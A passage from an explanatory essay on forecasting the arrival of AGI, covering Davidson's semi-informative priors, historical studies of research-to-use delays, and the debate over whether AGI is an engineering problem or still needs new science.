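For a forecast from the end of 2020 to 2036, f is 64 and n is 16. Davidson's central value for X was 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%. On his most optimistic reading of the historical record, X was 50, which gives 16/129, or about 12%.

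| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort | Chance by 2036, counting failures from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting failures from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A forecaster who is unsure which value is right can give weight to several and update the weights as failures accumulate. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave equal weight to 1/50 and 1/300. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 49/113, or 43%, if X is 50, and 299/363, or 82%, if X is 300. By the end of 2020 the weight on 1/50 would therefore have fallen from 50% to about 34%. The weighted chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7%, compared with 8% if the weights had stayed equal.

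With X at 300, the 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in a sixteen-year period only from 5.1% to 4.2%. Davidson concluded that the failures do not justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5%. Someone who put it that low would need other evidence, or would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, called it useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. The complaint is fair if you take the phrase literally. But a first-trial probability of 1/300 is another way of writing a 25% chance within a hundred years, and people can have a view on that without identifying a first trial. A more serious difficulty is that reasonable people will choose very different percentages.

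### How the kind of goal affects the settings

The number of failed trials depends on the starting date, and the right starting date depends on what was holding AGI back. If researchers lacked an idea, each year since 1956 that they searched without finding it is a failed trial. If they lacked hardware, and the ideas were already adequate or would have been easy to find on better machines, nobody could have succeeded before 2000, so earlier failures would be poor evidence about later chances. Davidson chose 2000 as an alternative start because computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable around then, at a price of $1 billion. The later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% if X is 50, but hardly changes it if X is 300.

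Similarly, the fact that nobody built an atomic bomb before 1938 is evidence of how hard fission was to discover, but almost no evidence of how long engineers would need afterwards.

Davidson also considered defining trials by research effort instead of calendar years, counting one each time the total number of years that researchers had spent on AI grew by 1%. This assumes diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts for as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He based this definition on an economic model of research and on evidence that the rate of progress stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century even as the number of researchers grew. He also considered counting a trial each time the computation used for the largest AI system grew by 1%. His central estimates for 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

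These definitions differ on whether more money would bring AGI sooner. If each trial is a calendar year, a tenfold budget has no effect. If each trial is an increase in computation, a rich company can fit decades of trials into a few years, which is how someone who thought AGI was engineering-limited would expect the work to go. Davidson gave the three definitions equal initial weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), his combined forecast reached only about 20% by 2100.

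The simple rule oddly implies that AGI was more likely in the first year of research than in any later year. If AGI needs several discoveries in sequence, the chance in the first year should be close to zero, as it is for the project with three discoveries. Davidson tested a version with ten successive steps, holding the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. The yearly chance started very low, overtook that of the simple rule after about fifty years, and then stayed within a factor of two of it. The versions end up close because he assumed nothing about how many steps remained in 2020, so there might have been only one left. If he had assumed five remained, the forecast would have been much lower.

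Under all these rules, a failure lowers the estimated chance of success next time, or at best leaves it no higher once enough time has passed. This suits a search for something of unknown difficulty, but not a goal with an end-point, meaning a level of effort by which success is nearly certain. In Davidson's example, the end-point is the amount of computation that evolution used to produce human intelligence, and the starting point, about twenty powers of ten lower, is based on running a human brain. He spread 80% of the probability evenly between them, so that each power of ten had a 4% chance of being the one needed, and kept the other 20% for amounts beyond the end-point.

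Under this scheme, each failure raises the chance for the next step because fewer steps remain. The first power of ten has a 4% chance, and after ten failures the eleventh has a chance of 4/60, or nearly 7%. The forecast for 2036 was 15% if spending on the largest system rose to $100 million, and 29% if it rose to $100 billion. Two forecasters can therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same failures, if one thinks they are searching for a missing principle and the other thinks they are working through a known range.

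Davidson acknowledged that his main framework is not much use when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come. For example, extending the trend is a better way to forecast when the number of transistors on a chip will pass some threshold. In this report's terms, the framework fits science-limited goals better than engineering-limited ones, and applying it to AGI assumes that nobody can list the remaining tasks.

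He also deliberately left out everything that AI researchers had achieved. The person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do, how they work, what experts expect or how much computation AGI might need. Davidson even excluded the judgment that the systems of the day were too far from AGI for it to arrive by 2023. He estimated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower his 8% for 2036 to 4.6%. He meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust, not as his whole opinion. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that AI capable of taking control from humanity was "pretty likely" within twenty years.

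### What the historical record measures

To test these models properly, someone would have to list goals that people wrote down when they set out, note which ones lacked a governing principle, and follow each until it was achieved or abandoned. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, but several researchers have measured something close to part of it.

Davidson drew on four comparisons to choose his first-trial probability, and considered all of them fairly weak:

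- **Ambitious technologies that an established field is trying to build.** He thought this the most relevant comparison, and took estimates from 1/300 to 1/50 from it.
- **Technologies that might transform society and that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** He counted about ten and expected fewer than half of one to arrive in a decade, so he doubted that the figure for AGI could be above 1/100.
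- **Past technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there had been two, he calculated an upper limit of 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had settled about one in 170 each year. He thought these data the best of the four and the least relevant.

The estimates from ambitious technologies come from a list of past successes, with start and end dates, in a supplement to Davidson's report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. DNA has two end dates, so counting it twice gives eleven periods, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78, matching Davidson's figures.

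| Start and end | Years | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the strong nuclear force (1930) to the atomic bomb (1945) | 15 | Discovery and construction |
| Components of DNA unknown (1927) to an account of how DNA, RNA and proteins are related (1957) | 30 | Discovery |
| Folk remedies for infection (1900) to most of today's classes of antibiotic (1962) | 62 | Discovery and trial |
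| No powered flight (1900) to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet (1969) | 69 | Construction |
| First general-purpose digital computer (1945) to three billion internet users (2015) | 70 | Mostly spread of use |
| No knowledge of electrons or quanta (1895) to the standard model of particle physics (1970) | 75 | Discovery |
| Start of electrification in the United States and Britain (1880) to its completion (1960) | 80 | Spread of use |
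| Lavoisier's definition of an element (1789) to Mendeleev's periodic table (1871) | 82 | Discovery |
| Components of DNA unknown (1927) to fast sequencing and gene editing (2020) | 93 | Discovery and construction |
| First solar panel (1881) to 2.6% of the world's electricity (2017) | 136 | Mostly spread of use |
| First commercial steam engine (1712) to 80% of American power (1860) | 148 | Mostly spread of use |

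Four of the eleven periods begin when the device already existed, so they mainly measure how long people took to adopt it. Without those four, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61. The choice of start and end points matters even more. Counting from 1900, it took three years to reach the Wright brothers' powered flight and 69 to reach the jumbo jet. For the bomb, the supplement counts from 1930 and gets fifteen years. Counting from the discovery of fission gives six and a half, because most of the fifteen years passed before the necessary science existed.

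The list also includes only successes, chosen after they happened, so it leaves out goals that have not been achieved, such as those of alchemy or a general cure for cancer. Davidson recognised this and divided his more cautious estimate by three to allow for it. He was right to lower the estimate, but the factor of three is a guess, since nobody has counted the failures.

The conjecture data are better because they include problems that nobody has solved. Researchers at AI Impacts, a forecasting group, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed each one and when, if ever, they settled it. They used a method from medical statistics that counts an open conjecture as having survived up to the present. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely.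 This means an open conjecture has a yearly chance of being settled of 0.693/117, or about 1/170.

That is some support for modeling discovery with exponential waits. On this record, a conjecture that has stood for a century is about as likely to be settled next year as a new one. The selection of conjectures could distort the rate in either direction, however. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, which would make the rate look too high, or because nobody could, which would make it look too low. AI systems may also have made the rate out of date. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they have settled a problem open since 1939, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that they have settled several of Paul Erdős's problems. The data do not separate conjectures that needed a new idea from those that were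 settled by long work with known methods.

### From research to use

Other researchers have measured the delay between a piece of research and its use. The American Defense Department did this on a large scale in the 1960s to find out what it was getting for its research budget. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams examined twenty weapons systems and other major pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missile, a navigation satellite and a night-vision scope. The teams looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, and traced it back to the work in which someone first had the idea and tried it. They identified 710 such pieces of work.

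Basic research commissioned to solve a particular problem took about nine years to reach a weapons system, while some of the basic research done simply to extend knowledge took twenty years or more. These figures group research by motive, so they don't compare engineering-limited with science-limited work. Commissioned research can discover a missing principle, and a scientist working out of curiosity may measure something that fits existing theory.

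The teams' method also limited the delays they could find. They counted only work done since the Second World War and finished collecting data by the middle of 1967, so no delay they found could be much longer than twenty years. They started from equipment that the armed forces had built or developed, so they missed ideas that never led to such equipment. Each team had about three months. The department warned in the preface that the project had not studied the role of basic science comprehensively.

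The tasks in an engineering-limited goal may not all be known at the start. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, an article in *Science*, compared the new weapons with ones that did the same job ten to twenty years earlier. The improvements came from the combined effect of many innovations, only 10% of which existed when the earlier weapon was designed, so its designers could not have listed most of the steps to its successor. But progress did not depend on any single breakthrough, and if one small invention failed to appear, another could often take its place. In that respect, the work was closer to the project with thirty tasks than to the one with three discoveries.

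The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, responded with a study known as TRACES. The researchers traced a handful of innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, much further back than the Hindsight teams had. They classed about 70% of the important events as research done without a practical mission. About 70% of those events were complete twenty years before the innovation appeared, compared with only 38% of the events that had a practical mission. Ten years before, the figures were 85% and 62%.

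Each agency found that the kind of research it paid for was especially valuable. They examined different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement but probably not all of it, because the Hindsight data include fewer events towards the start of their twenty years. That might be because the teams relied on what people could recall and find in old files.

We would expect the TRACES pattern if basic principles tend to come first and engineering later. But TRACES started from innovations that had succeeded and worked backwards, so it could not show how often early science leads to innovation. Both studies also start timing only once somebody has had the idea, so neither measured the wait for it, which is the uncertain part of a science-limited goal.

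Patents allow the same kind of tracing for millions of inventions at once. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the shortest chains of citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers. A patent that cites a paper directly is one step from science, and a patent that cites that patent is two. About 61% of the patents linked back to a paper, and 80% of the cited papers linked forward to a patent. The distance from a linked patent to the nearest paper, or from a linked paper to the nearest patent, was typically two to four steps.

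This comes closer to sorting inventions by how much they depend on recent science, but citation distance measures that dependence imperfectly. Patent applicants and examiners cite papers partly for legal reasons, to establish what was already known, and the inventor may never have read them. The abandoned attempts that a forecaster would most like to count often leave no patent.

The same problem affects *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018), which covers only papers that at least one American patent had cited. For most of these papers, citations from patents came later than citations from other papers. Some got little attention for years before becoming popular with inventors. The papers that scientists cited most were largely different from those that patents cited most, so a discovery's fame among scientists is a poor guide to whether anyone is about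 to use it.

*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, examined treatments and preventive measures that had become the subject of very highly cited clinical studies. The median delay between the first description of an intervention and its highly cited study was 24 years. These cases were again selected for their prominence, and the delay again excludes the time it took to make the discovery.

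An earlier study, published by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues in 2003, is more useful because it starts with promising findings and follows them forward. They found 101 papers from 1979 to 1983, in leading basic science journals, in which researchers clearly stated that their finding promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had been tested in a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five had led to a licensed use, and doctors were using only one of those widely. The study does not separate findings that failed because the biology was wrong from findings that nobody had the money or interest to develop. But about twenty years later, most of the 101 had not reached a published randomised trial, and any average delay calculated from the successes would leave those out.

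## The view that AGI is now an engineering problem

The best-known statement of this view comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). If he was right, AGI was already an engineering-limited goal, and the remaining work was to build larger computers, train models on them and deploy those models.

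Whether Altman's claim is right depends largely on what "traditionally" means. TIME presented the claim alongside OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is less demanding than one that requires a system to handle virtually any cognitive task, so Altman could be right about AGI in OpenAI's sense but wrong about it in the stricter sense.

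Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has held a more detailed version of this view since 2017. The podcaster Patel questioned him about it at length in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", Amodei had argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter much: raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Computation comes first, and most of the other items are ways of making good use of a lot of it.

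### The argument step by step

Put together, the statements of Altman, Amodei and others amount to this argument:

1. One general method, training a large neural network on broad data towards a scalable objective, has produced many different abilities.
2. More computation and data have improved the results at a regular rate.
3. Companies can buy more of both.
4. The abilities still missing will yield to the same method.
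5. So the date of AGI depends on chips, electricity, data and money.

The fourth step carries the most weight, and people who hold the view often leave it unstated. Without it, the conclusion does not follow.

The best evidence that one method produces many abilities comes from developers broadening the training data. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from roughly a billion words of literary text and did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a general sample of the internet and gained abilities that nobody had trained it to have. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect fitting a line through the data, though not very well. Amodei expects broader training to have the same effect in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers started with mathematics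 contests, moved on to programming, and by early 2026 were adding many other tasks.

OpenAI also learned early from reinforcement learning to try scale first. Altman credits two of its researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, with scaling it up just to see where it would break, when the conventional wisdom was that it did not scale. The result was a system that played the video game Dota.

For the regular returns, Altman offered a rule of thumb in February 2025. The intelligence of a model, he wrote, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

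intelligence ≈ a × log(resources) + b

Here a and b are constants. Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources required by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, three steps take a thousand times. Amodei said that Anthropic saw the same pattern in a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks, although Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for that kind of training. Altman's rule doesn't specify the level of intelligence that counts as AGI, so it gives the resources needed for the next step but not the number of steps. A governing principle would have to give at least a rough estimate of that number.

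Such a rule also makes progress extremely expensive, so the argument holds only if buyers keep paying. Altman argued that the economic value of each step grows much faster than its cost. In September 2025 he described a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. A year's output would draw roughly a tenth as much power as the whole United States uses on average. He expected this to take years and to need innovation in chips, power, construction and robotics, all of which are recognisably engineering. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he named transistors and electricity as the main physical bottlenecks. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October he wanted OpenAI's robots to build data centres.

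Companies reach financial limits before physical ones, and Amodei gave an example. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and took in only $800 billion, he said, it would inevitably go bankrupt. With fivefold annual growth, it would take in only $250 billion. So companies can buy the inputs, but only about as fast as they are willing to commit money based on their own sales forecasts.

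OpenAI had a similar worry in early 2025 and spread its efforts across consumer apps and media in case revenue fell short. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman later called this absurd because the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected.

Data looked like the weakest input when Altman made his claim in January 2025. Windows Central noted that reports at the time said a lack of high-quality text was stalling progress. Developers have since built practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so they can make some of the training data they once had to find. Patel thought these tasks counted against the engineering view. He asked why anyone would build them to teach a model Slack or other software if it could learn as people do. Amodei replied that the tasks serve the same purpose as broad internet text did for GPT-2, which was to make the model generalise beyond its training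 set.

His reply returns to the fourth step, and Amodei agrees that the technical doubt lies there. Amodei was very confident about tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. He kept "a little bit of uncertainty" about tasks without them, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He said that skills learned on checkable tasks were already spreading to the others, but he could imagine this stopping partway.

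Some evidence for this view is that its holders can name remaining tasks and then finish some of them. In February 2026 Amodei said that models could not yet use computers reliably enough, and that this was limiting their use in ordinary jobs. Their scores on a standard test of computer use had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. In September OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra had "really crossed the threshold", in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Brockman was promoting the model, but Fried also described it working directly inside design and engineering software. Solving a problem within months of identifying it is the kind of progress we should expect if AGI is limited by engineering.

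### Today's recipe, or today's recipe and a few more ideas

People who call AGI an engineering problem make one of two claims. The strong claim is that current methods are enough to build it. The weak claim is that developers need further improvements, but only of familiar kinds.

Amodei comes close to the strong version. Current models learn in two ways. They pick up broad knowledge and skill during training, and afterwards they can learn for a while from the text in front of them, called the context. He estimates that a context of a million words or word fragments holds as much as a person reads in days or weeks. Amodei said that the two ways of learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he did not know for sure. To learn a job over six months, a model might need a context ten or a hundred times longer. Patel objected that models get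 worse as contexts lengthen. Amodei attributed this to training models with short contexts and then running them with long ones, and he called the remedy engineering. His answer treats the problem as engineering-limited by the third working test, because it attributes the failure to how the models are built.

Altman made a strong claim in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025: "The least-likely part of the work is behind us". He later told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, but took it back a few days later, saying he had meant it spiritually. According to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he settled for the weak version, that reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one.

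The forecast depends heavily on the size of the breakthroughs. If AGI needs ten in sequence, each with an exponential wait, as used earlier, averaging six months, the total averages five years with a standard deviation of √10 × 0.5, or about 1.6 years. A single discovery with an average wait of five years has a standard deviation of five years. Many small discoveries are therefore much more like a list of tasks than a single large discovery is, especially if some can substitute for others, as Sherwin and Isenson found with weapons. But Altman did not list his breakthroughs, and unless somebody can say what they have to achieve, there is little reason to be sure they are all medium-sized.

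In August 2026, Nvidia wrapped Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in software that gave it a lasting memory, and added a supervisor that pushed it to change strategy when it kept repeating itself. Nvidia tested the system on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules are not given. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that the score rose from about 30% to 100%, with no change to the model itself. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those is not a perfect score on the benchmark. The gain over the model alone was still very large, and it came from parts that programmers already knew how to build.

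Brockman regards the choice of parts as "details", including whether a model stores memories in its own weights or in written notes, and even whether it is a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He said that two years earlier, people at OpenAI would have insisted on very long contexts, but that letting models write things down had turned out to go "unreasonably far". He and Amodei were therefore backing different remedies for the same weakness. This is reassuring for a project, since one remedy can fail without stopping the other. It also shows that neither man could have said beforehand which would work, so they cannot use the principle they rely on to choose between designs at that level.

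The strong version is hard to test because the recipe keeps changing. ChatGPT launched in 2022 without the long step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's models learned two years later. Altman himself wrote of the ideas behind a "reasoning breakthrough", and counted the insights that led to the reasoning model o3 as hard-won science. Anyone who called the recipe complete in 2022 would have missed something important. Amodei can still say that his 2017 hypothesis has held, because "an objective that scales" covers reinforcement learning as well as predicting text. But almost any success would probably fit a hypothesis that broad. To make it testable, its proponents would have to specify the recipe as of a given date and predict what it will achieve without additions.

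### The dates the view implies

If AGI needs a certain amount of computation, growth in computation determines when it arrives. Suppose AGI takes N times as much as the largest training run so far, and the largest run grows by a factor g each year. The wait is

log N / log g years.

If AGI needs 1,000 times more computation (N) and computation grows fourfold each year (g), AGI is five years away. If that estimate of N is too low by a factor of 77, the factor by which Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235, AGI comes only about three years later. People who accept the argument can therefore be vague about how much computation is needed and still give narrow dates. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the thousandfold increase takes ten years and the same error adds more than six. The formula is useless if no amount of computation would be enough for the method.

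Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known such forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that larger computers were roughly tripling the effective computation behind the best models each year, and that better algorithms were roughly tripling it again. Together these gains would multiply it about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He added gains from "unhobbling", which meant removing obvious handicaps, for instance by letting a model use tools or reason at length. He found it strikingly plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also recognised that spending cannot keep multiplying for long, so if AGI had not arrived by about 2030, progress would probably slow a great deal and AGI might take much longer.

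OpenAI has set itself dated milestones, as an engineering project would. The Decoder reported that the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by early 2028. According to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026), Altman announced on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had the intern-level system. OpenAI both chose the milestone and judged whether it had been reached, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

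Other forecasts have a mixed record.

| Who, and when | Forecast | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | A "country of geniuses" in 2026, maybe 2027 | Amodei said in February 2026 that it had clearly not arrived; 2027 remains |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Agents came; Amodei later put the speed-up from coding models in mid-2025 at perhaps 5% |
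| Amodei, 2025 | Models write 90% of lines of code within three to six months | True at Anthropic and some of its customers, by his account |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights in 2026 | Right: models settled open problems in mathematics |

The forecasts about particular abilities have done well, especially where a computer or a mathematician can check the result. The effect on companies came more slowly. Amodei thought coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% by February 2026, and Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but finished about 20% less work.

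The predicted date for the whole goal has not come much closer. When Amodei named 2026 or 2027, that was one to three years away. Sixteen months later, he gave even odds that it would arrive within one to three years. He had always called the date a hunch that might be off by a year or two, so the slip is small, but a project on schedule would have had less time left.

Amodei also put 90% on reaching the goal within ten years. Together with an even chance within three years, this is consistent with waiting for a discovery. If the yearly chance of success stays constant and the total reaches 50% in three years, it reaches 1 − 0.5^(10/3), or 90%, in ten. Many other curves would fit the same two numbers, and he attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events such as a war over Taiwan. Still, his forecast covers a much wider range of dates than a list of well-understood tasks would give.

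In August 2026 Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI may well meet that date, since it will decide what to call AGI and Brockman already thinks the company has reached it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also said in August that the industry had achieved AGI for many tasks. By Amodei's standard, AGI should be obvious without an announcement. He said that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed.

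### Who gains from the view

Altman and Amodei sell AI and need outside funding to build more of it. Just after Altman's January 2025 post, Futurism observed that it fitted OpenAI's business proposition perfectly, since the company was promising results if it got more funding and computing power. 新智元 likewise tied Altman's end-of-2026 date to OpenAI's plan to list its shares the following year. These financial interests are good reasons to discount the confidence of company heads, especially any date they announce shortly before raising money, but have little bearing on whether the argument is sound.

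The company heads have not always talked up the prospect, either. Two weeks after his post, Altman was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Amodei spends less on computing than some competitors, which Patel found hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei explained that he was more certain of the technology than of how quickly customers would pay for it.

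Some people with much less to gain hold similar views. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2020 that enlarging simple neural networks might be enough to reach AGI, when few laboratories were acting on the idea. He later saw the reasoning models as another breakthrough. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. Kokotajlo regards the technology as very dangerous and wants companies to slow down, yet *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, has AGI arriving within a few years. The scenario is closer to the weak version of the view, because AI systems discover some of the missing methods themselves. Aschenbrenner has more to gain, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

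These cases show that a person can reach the view without being paid to. They add less support than the same number of independent judgments would, because Branwen, Kokotajlo and the company heads are all extending the same few trends. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote the classic argument for general methods and more computation, the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He accepts much of the first three steps but rejects the fourth, because he does not think large language models are the right thing to scale.

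## The view that AGI still needs new science

Like Sutton, people who think AGI still needs new science do not expect today's methods to supply every missing ability. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in 1955, held this view long before large language models existed. In an introduction for general readers, McCarthy (2007) said that a few people hoped to reach human-level intelligence by writing many more programs of the existing kind and compiling huge stores of facts. He reported that most researchers thought the goal required fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when anyone would reach it. He thought the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them.

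Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was less hopeful. The New York Times quoted him that year as wanting 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and expecting the work to take between five and 500 years. Later versions of the quote add some Maxwells and Faradays.

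The joke puts discovery first and a fairly modest amount of engineering after it, which is the right order for a science-limited goal. Even the range of dates is more reasonable than it sounds. If AI needed one discovery, and the wait for it were exponentially distributed with a mean of 150 years, there would be about a 93% chance of the wait lasting between five and 500 years.

McCarthy did not think the missing ideas had to be complicated. In a recording transcribed as *John McCarthy*, he imagined a textbook on AI written after 200 years of work, and said its hardest chapter would explain why nobody had thought of the answer sooner. His example was logic. Leibniz invented binary numbers, but it took another 150 years for George Boole to invent propositional calculus, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and Boole then missed the predicate calculus. Neither man lacked the equipment to take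 the next step. McCarthy was still sure of eventual success, and said in a 2004 talk that scientists had solved plenty of other difficult problems. In his slides for the talk, he doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoffs was on any path to human-level AI (McCarthy, 2004).

His forecast has held up better than his diagnosis. He worked mostly on logic and expected it to matter a great deal, but the large advances since 2007 came from neural networks trained with enormous computation. Nobody has made a 1970s computer do what those networks do. McCarthy could have replied that we still lack the idea that would make it possible, and that would be hard to disprove. But some of the new ideas he was waiting for may have arrived since he wrote, and we can't tell from his argument how many are left.

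### Five differences from the Manhattan Project

In 2019 Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argued against calls for a crash programme in AI. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, they wrote that the comparison fails on the state of the science, the definition of the problem, the concentration of experts, the money and the urgency. They were responding in part to Ron Brachman, formerly of DARPA, who had said that building a system with the competence of a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project.

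They put most weight on the science. When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and they said its staff had to add very little to that science. That is slightly too strong, because xenon and plutonium-240 surprised the project, but neither overturned the theory of fission. In AI, they argued, nobody understood the principles behind intelligence, whether biological or artificial, or even how animals learn and reason so flexibly about the world.

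This is still an accurate description in 2026. Researchers can train far more capable systems than they could in 2019, but they have no agreed theory that explains flexible learning in animals or predicts which abilities a new model will have. Whether AGI requires such a theory is a separate question. The history of the bomb is not enough to answer it, since Rocketdyne built engines that flew without ever fully understanding combustion instability.

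Martin and Halina also pointed out that the bomb was a tightly defined problem. Once physicists knew that enough atoms of the right kind in a small enough space would explode, they had to work out how to pack them together. AI researchers in 2019 had no comparable set of problems to work through. Some, including Hassabis, now have lists, but nobody can show that finishing such a list would produce AGI.

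The bomb's builders also knew when they had finished, because the Trinity test clearly showed that the device worked. Martin and Halina doubted that AGI would be as obvious, since researchers who study animals cannot agree on what counts as general intelligence. They have turned out to be right. In October 2026, the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) joked in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that a rival company's AGI had arrived the month before, while Hassabis was still forecasting that AGI was two or three years away.

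Hassabis's proposed Einstein Test would be a demanding way to settle such arguments, but reporters give different accounts of it. In 程's version, developers give a system only the science known before 1901 and see whether it can produce Einstein's 1905 papers. In Kanchwala's version, the cutoff is 1911 and the target is general relativity.

Martin and Halina conceded that success is easy to recognise in narrow tasks, such as chess or recognising faces. They thought the comparison still failed, because a collection of narrow tasks is many projects, each with its own aim. That argument is weaker against Davidson's economic definition, which a collection of narrower systems could meet even if they were built one at a time.

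The point about experts concerned the refugees from Central Europe who joined a new generation of American physicists in the 1930s. During the war, they worked towards a single goal, while AI researchers worked for competing companies in 2019 and still do. Some companies have since concentrated their own efforts. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said Google had pooled its computing resources to build the largest models it could, after previously working on two or three versions at once. A crash programme probably suffers less from this kind of division than Martin and Halina suggest, since competing teams can try different approaches.

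What they wrote about money is now out of date. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and they thought that only a wealthy state could spend that much on a single project, probably only in wartime. No AI project then came near that figure. DARPA had just promised $2 billion for AI over five years. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in one round, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (The Paper, 2026). Total investment in AI is now in the trillions of dollars, nearly all of it private.

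Their warning about money therefore applies more strongly. They called a crash programme in a field without known principles a much riskier investment, and companies have now made that investment.

The urgency is harder to compare. Allied scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, although the German project turned out to be nowhere near one. AI companies fear each other's products, a milder motive, and some of their leaders also fear the technology, which is a reason to slow down as well as to hurry. Kanchwala notes that Hassabis warned at a summit in Dublin of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards.

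Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal while people argued over what form it should take and who should control it. If the comparison is right, AGI may not arrive on any single day, and it could also be misguided to search for a single missing principle.

### LeCun and a different approach

Yann LeCun wants a larger change than any other prominent researcher who thinks something is missing. He objects to systems trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, but not to neural networks in general. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In 2023 he called large language models "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

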